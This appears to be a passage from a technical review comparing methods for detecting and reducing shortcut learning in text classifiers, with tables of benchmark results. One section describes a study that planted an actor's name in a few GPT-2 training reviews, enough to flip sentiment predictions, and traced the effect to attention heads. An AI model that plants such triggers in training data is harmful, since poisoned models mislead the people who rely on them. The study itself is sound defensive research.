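For toxicity, a transfer test could follow *xList-Hate* (2026), which trains hate speech classifiers on one dataset and tests them on others without adaptation. One of its datasets, HateXplain, includes human rationales, so researchers could check a selector's choices as well as its predictions. But those rationales are an uncertain standard. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports an agreement score of only 0.49 between HateXplain's annotators on which words support the label, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

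## How does sentence selection compare with other debiasing methods and with large language models?

Most methods against shortcuts don't change the classifier's input. The classifier still reads "I wrote this review in Tokyo," but training makes the city name less useful for predicting the rating. These methods therefore lack sentence selection's guarantee that excluded text can't influence the predictor. But several of them can weaken a cue that runs through the whole text, such as writing style, which a sentence selector can't leave out.

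### Giving more weight to counterexamples

Suppose 900 of 1,000 one-star reviews open with a city and the other 100 open with a country. Those 100 are counterexamples, because the shortcut points to the wrong rating. Ordinary training averages the loss over all 1,000 reviews, so a classifier that relies on the opening is penalized on only a tenth of them. If the loss on each counterexample counts nine times, the two groups have equal influence.

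Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) uses labels that record which group each training text belongs to, and minimizes the loss on the group where the classifier does worst. JTT, the method from *Just Train Twice*, doesn't use group labels in training. It trains an ordinary classifier, then trains a second one with extra weight on the texts that the first got wrong. This assumes that the first classifier's mistakes are mostly counterexamples, though some may be difficult or mislabeled texts.

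A product of experts (PoE) trains the classifier alongside a deliberately biased model, which might see only the suspected shortcut. Training uses their combined prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a task has two labels and the main classifier still gives them equal probability. If the biased model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9, so the example changes the main classifier little. On a counterexample, where the biased model gives the right label a probability of only 0.1, the training signal to the main classifier is nine times as strong. Developers discard the biased model after training.

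Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts with an ordinary classifier and retrains only its last layer, on data in which all groups are the same size. Zhou and Zhu explain that ordinary training already produces good internal features for both the real evidence and the shortcut, so changing how the last layer weighs them may be enough.

Their own method, CCR, selects among these internal features instead of words. It first trains BERT with a penalty that makes the features in the last layer less correlated. It then retrains that layer, giving more weight to misclassified texts and rewarding features whose removal would turn a right prediction into a wrong one. CR, the causal rationalization method, applies a similar score to words. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with two-label versions of the Yelp and Beer tasks.

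| Method | CivilComments | MNLI | Yelp, author style | Beer, concept occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 57.4 | 67.9 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| JTT | 69.3 | 72.6 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| AFR | 68.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| CCR | 70.7 | 75.2 | 88.7 | 93.0 |
| Group DRO | 69.9 | 77.7 | not tested | not tested |
| DFR | 70.1 | 74.7 | not tested | not tested |

CCR improved the result for author style, the kind of shortcut on which A2R did worst, but the evidence is weak because each experiment used a single random seed. The first three scores in the author-style column are consistent with a worst group of 240 reviews. If so, JTT classified two more reviews in that group correctly than ordinary BERT did, and AFR classified one more.

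The reward for necessary features also explains only part of CCR's improvement. Alone, the reward raised worst-group accuracy on author style from 85.0% to 85.8%, while making the features less correlated raised it to 86.6%. The reward has the same weakness as CR's score, because it can also be high for a shortcut.

### Mixing two texts with the same label

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, dilute the shortcut inside the network. Their method, InterpoLL, first trains a small model called TinyBERT and treats the texts that it misclassifies as counterexamples. For every other text $x_i$, it picks a random counterexample $x_j$ with the same label and mixes their internal representations:

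$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Enc}(x_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Enc}(x_j),$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The classifier then learns to predict the shared label from the mixture.

For example, one internal feature might be +1 for a city and −1 for a country, and another might be −1 for bad food. Mixing a one-star review that mentions a city with one that mentions a country, using $\lambda = 0.3$, reduces the city signal from 1 to $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The food signal stays at −1 because both reviews complain about the food. Mixing could also dilute style signals, because it applies to everything the network has encoded about the text.

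The next table shows accuracy in percent. The first two columns are averages over MNLI, FEVER and QQP. QQP is a set of question pairs labeled by whether they are duplicates. The challenge tests, which include HANS, contain many examples on which common shortcuts fail.

| Method | Ordinary tests | Challenge tests | CivilComments, minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 87.8 | 50.7 | 63.5 |
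| PoE | 86.5 | 61.0 | 69.6 |
| JTT | 86.8 | 62.2 | 69.9 |
| DFR | 87.0 | 62.8 | 69.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| InterpoLL | 87.4 | 67.1 | 73.9 |

Averaged over five runs, InterpoLL beat methods that use more information about the shortcut and lost only 0.4 points on the ordinary tests. A 3-billion-parameter T5 language model also improved, from 70.8% to 77.3% on five test sets, so the benefit isn't limited to BERT.

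Korakakis and colleagues say InterpoLL needs no prior knowledge of which texts are counterexamples. But like environment inference, it works only if the first model learns the shortcut. If InterpoLL's first model, TinyBERT, learns the real evidence instead, the mixing will dilute that evidence.

### Rewriting the training texts

*RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) changes the data instead of the training method. It defines a shortcut as a small set of words that alone lead to the same prediction as the full text, when that prediction is wrong. This is close to the definition of a rationale, because the words in a good rationale also lead to the same prediction as the full text.

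RAZOR searches for such words indirectly. It summarizes each text by how distinctive its words are and where they appear, then looks for texts whose summaries differ most from those of texts with another label. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes several new versions of each of these texts, and a separate call checks that the label still fits. RAZOR replaces the original with the version that looks most like texts with other labels, then repeats the process.

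In FEVER, where negation often goes with refuted claims, RAZOR cut the number of negating words by 36% without being programmed to look for them. On an adversarial version of the test set, it raised BERT's accuracy from 64.1% to 66.7% and RoBERTa's from 67.0% to 69.2%. With PoE, BERT reached 65.2% and RoBERTa 68.0%. The difference between RAZOR and PoE could be chance, because the standard deviations were as high as 2.8 points. Yang and colleagues also trained a BERT model on SNLI and tested it on MNLI, where RAZOR raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 74.1%.

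The RAZOR experiments cover only fact checking and sentence pairs. Making the words similar across labels is reasonable in these tasks, because a claim alone shouldn't reveal whether the evidence supports it. In restaurant reviews, the same procedure would also target "delicious," which is real evidence of a positive review. The experiments don't show how well RAZOR would preserve such evidence.

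### What each method needs and can remove

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Can it weaken a style cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence selection | Evidence in a separate sentence that predicts better than the shortcut | The predictor's input | No |
| INVRAT | Environments in which the shortcut's strength differs | Which text the selector chooses | Only if the selector can leave out the stylistic words |
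| Group DRO and DFR | Group labels and counterexamples | The training loss or the last layer | Yes, if the groups record style |
| JTT, AFR and CCR | Counterexamples that a first model handles badly | The weight of each text | Yes |
| PoE | A biased model that captures the shortcut | How much each text teaches the classifier | Yes, if the biased model captures style |
| InterpoLL | Counterexamples that a small model gets wrong | Internal representations | Probably |
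| RAZOR | A language model that can rewrite texts without changing their labels | The training texts | Partly, through word choice |

Sentence selection has an advantage when the data contain too few counterexamples to reweight. When the city and country name shortcut in Yelp was at full strength, A2R had almost no gap, while AFR barely improved on BERT. Most real datasets contain at least some texts that contradict the shortcut, so the other methods can reduce its influence while losing much less ordinary accuracy than A2R.

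### Finding the shortcut first

Several of these methods assume that the developer can name the shortcut. UNMASK, the 2026 system by Ravuru and Srivastava, tries to find it automatically. It isn't a rationale-selection method, since its classifiers read the whole text before and after debiasing. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negating word in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false.
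2. A program runs the code on 5,000 training texts. It keeps patterns that have a statistically significant link to a label in one part of these data and again in another.
3. The program looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier still predicts the linked label unusually often, the pattern goes to the next step.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the label. The code confirms the removal, and another language model checks the label without being told what it should be. If the edits lower the predicted probability of the linked label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the pattern counts as a shortcut.
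5. The confirmed patterns divide the training texts into groups for methods such as DFR.

A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edited texts kept their labels. The edits often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

In movie reviews, UNMASK found opinion words strongly linked to the label, but none of the 13 patterns it could test counted as a shortcut. When GPT-4o removed the words without changing the opinion, BERT's predictions barely changed. Ravuru and Srivastava then debiased a classifier against eight of these patterns anyway. Most methods had little effect, but LEACE, which erases chosen directions from the internal representation, cut accuracy on IMDB from 92.1% to 72.2%, which shows that removing a pattern because it correlates with the label can also remove evidence for the correct label.

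The table shows results for several methods that use UNMASK's groups and for JTT, which doesn't use them. The CivilComments columns give worst-group accuracy, and all values are percentages.

| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| JTT | 58.2 | 72.5 | not tested | not tested |
| PoE | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
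| PoE with group weights | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| DFR, whole network | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| DFR, last layer only | not listed | not listed | 71.8 | 72.1 |

On CivilComments, retraining the last layer with automatically found groups scored about the same as the 70.1% that earlier work reported with hand-labeled groups. The patterns covered six of the dataset's eight identities, missing "male" and "female." On sentence pairs, retraining only the last layer did no better than ordinary training, and PoE did best.

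Even the best BERT result on HANS leaves most of the problem unsolved. A model that always answered that the second sentence follows from the first would score 50%. BERT's accuracy rose from 1.4% to only 19.3% on one of the three types of misleading pairs, in which the words of the second sentence appear as an unbroken sequence in the first.

UNMASK can't find every kind of shortcut, because each pattern must be a simple rule that a program can check. It should easily find the word "honestly," but it would detect Shakespeare's style only through words such as "thou."

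Removing shortcuts also didn't generally help the models with new tasks. Ravuru and Srivastava used their MNLI models to classify movie opinions and news topics without further training. The debiased model scored lower than the ordinary one in 23 of 30 comparisons, though most of the drops were small and many were well within the variation between runs. JTT was the main exception, raising RoBERTa's accuracy by 3.0 points on movie opinions and 9.0 on news, but it lowered BERT's by 12.6 on news.

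They suggest that patterns that are shortcuts in MNLI may be useful in other tasks. Transfer to other tasks is different from transfer to new data for the same task. On GLUE-X, a collection of tests of the second kind, InterpoLL raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 72.4%.

### Classifiers that model the whole text

BERT classifiers are discriminative: they estimate how likely each label is given the text. A generative classifier instead estimates how likely the text is under each label and picks the label that makes it most likely. Kasa and colleagues found that generative text classifiers rely more on shortcuts than discriminative ones, although earlier work, mostly on images, had suggested that they rely less.

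The likely reason is that a generative classifier has to account for every word:

$$\log P(x \mid y) = \sum_j \log P(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y).$$

Suppose a Shakespearean style makes each of 20 words 1.2 times as likely under a negative label as under a positive one. Together, those words favor the negative label by a factor of $1.2^{20}$, or about 38, which outweighs a word like "superb" that is ten times as likely under a positive label. If the rationale includes "superb" but not the style words, "superb" can decide the label, because words outside the rationale contribute nothing to the predictor's decision.

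To separate this effect from differences between networks, Kasa and colleagues trained a small generative network and a discriminative network of similar size on artificial data. One feature was real evidence for the label, and another agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy. As they added irrelevant features, its performance fell to near chance, while the discriminative network's performance fell only slightly.

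On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 44.8% for BERT and 32.8% for a generative GPT-2. These models differ in more than the classification rule, and each score comes from one run. The smallest generative model had an accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 of 0.833, which a model would get by labeling every comment "not toxic," so it probably learned nothing useful, not even a shortcut. Kasa and colleagues instead describe its worst-group accuracy of 0% as complete failure on the hardest group.

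They also tested a GPT-2 model that reads the text first and then predicts a word for the label, which is closer to how people usually classify text with language models. It scored 40.6% in the worst group, a version trained from scratch scored 54.0%, and a BERT of similar size scored 42.2%. The weakness of generative classifiers therefore doesn't imply that a language model answering a prompt is unusually vulnerable to shortcuts.

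Comparisons between papers are unreliable here. In the four papers compared that report it, ordinary BERT's score for the worst or minority groups on CivilComments ranges from 44.8% to 63.5%. That difference is larger than most of the gains from debiasing.

### How a language model uses a name

A language model trained on large amounts of text can still learn a shortcut during later training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify two-sentence excerpts from movie reviews. In 72 of about 24,900 training reviews, they inserted one actor's name into positive reviews or another's into negative ones.

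That was enough to change many predictions. GPT-2 correctly classified 84.1% of positive reviews with their original actor names, but 54.3% with the name linked to negative reviews. For negative reviews, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the name linked to positive reviews. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name was linked to the opposite opinion.

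To find which components contributed to the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name. They then copied the internal values of one component at a time from the second run into the first. If this changed the output, that component contributed to the shortcut.

The shortcut worked mainly through a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. One head in the last layer had the largest effect. It attended more to the planted name than to a neutral name and pushed the output toward the linked label.

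GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its representation of the name contains nothing about the words that follow. The attention head can therefore derive a label from the name without using the rest of the review. The components that Eshuijs and colleagues identified accounted for 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative reviews. Switching off such heads greatly reduced the shortcut's effect and did little damage to other classifications.

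A sentence selector would have trouble with this cue. In one of the paper's examples, the same sentence names the actor and says that the reviewer fell asleep. Switching off a head could reduce the name's influence while keeping the opinion.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these results don't show how strong such shortcuts are in current models. But newer models also had clear weaknesses in other tests. Zhou and colleagues found large gaps for trained Llama models on some shortcuts, and in Eftekharizadeh's 2026 experiments, small language models often followed a false claim about an expert's choice.

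Data for evaluating language models can contain shortcuts too. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two steps of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a benchmark for models that judge other models' answers. In its math section, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was strongly associated with the preferred answer (odds ratio 22.7). They didn't test whether any judging model relies on the phrase.

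### Training models to explain their answers

A language model can also learn from explanations that people write in their own words. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* tests whether this leads models to use better evidence. The models were versions of T5, BART and GPT-2 with 140 to 774 million parameters. Some learned to give only the label, and others to give the label and then an explanation.

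The experimenters tested the models on sentence pairs and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They used challenge sets such as HANS and ordinary test examples in which telltale words pointed to the wrong answer. For example, answer choices containing "fountain" were correct unusually often in the training questions, so a question was hard if a wrong choice contained "fountain".

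On sentence pairs, explanations made BART and GPT-2 more robust when there was little training data. With more data, explanations made most of these models less robust on several measures. The T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations at every data size, although the larger one improved on another measure. On the multiple-choice questions, explanations generally helped the largest BART and GPT-2 models but tended to hurt the smaller ones when they trained on all 7,598 questions.

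Larger models benefited more within each family, so today's much larger models might benefit more still, but that is an extrapolation. Unlike sentence selection, these explanations don't exclude any text from the prediction.

### Selecting evidence with a language model

A developer could combine the two approaches by calling a language model twice, first to copy the sentences that describe the food and then to predict the rating from those sentences alone. Unlike a selector that learns only from ratings, the model receives a description of the task in the first call. If the model wasn't trained on the Yelp reviews, it can't have learned to choose "Tokyo" from their link between cities and ratings.

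The second call is protected from the excluded text only if a program checks that the first call copied whole sentences exactly. If the first call wrote a summary instead, it could include its judgment of the rating. Even with exact copies, the city name could influence which sentences the first call chooses, and a style cue would remain in the copied sentences.

CURATOR's tests show that a selector can find evidence for a language model in unfamiliar documents. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama models on full texts with reversed shortcuts. Neither study measured how a two-call classifier performs when a shortcut reverses. A direct test would give the same language model the anti-test reviews, once in full and once as extracted sentences.

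The Yelp city and country names would leave little room for improvement, because Llama3-8b lost only about two points of accuracy when their link to the labels reversed. Inserting irrelevant opinions, such as "My car is dirty" in a hotel review, would better test whether the instruction helps the model choose the right evidence.
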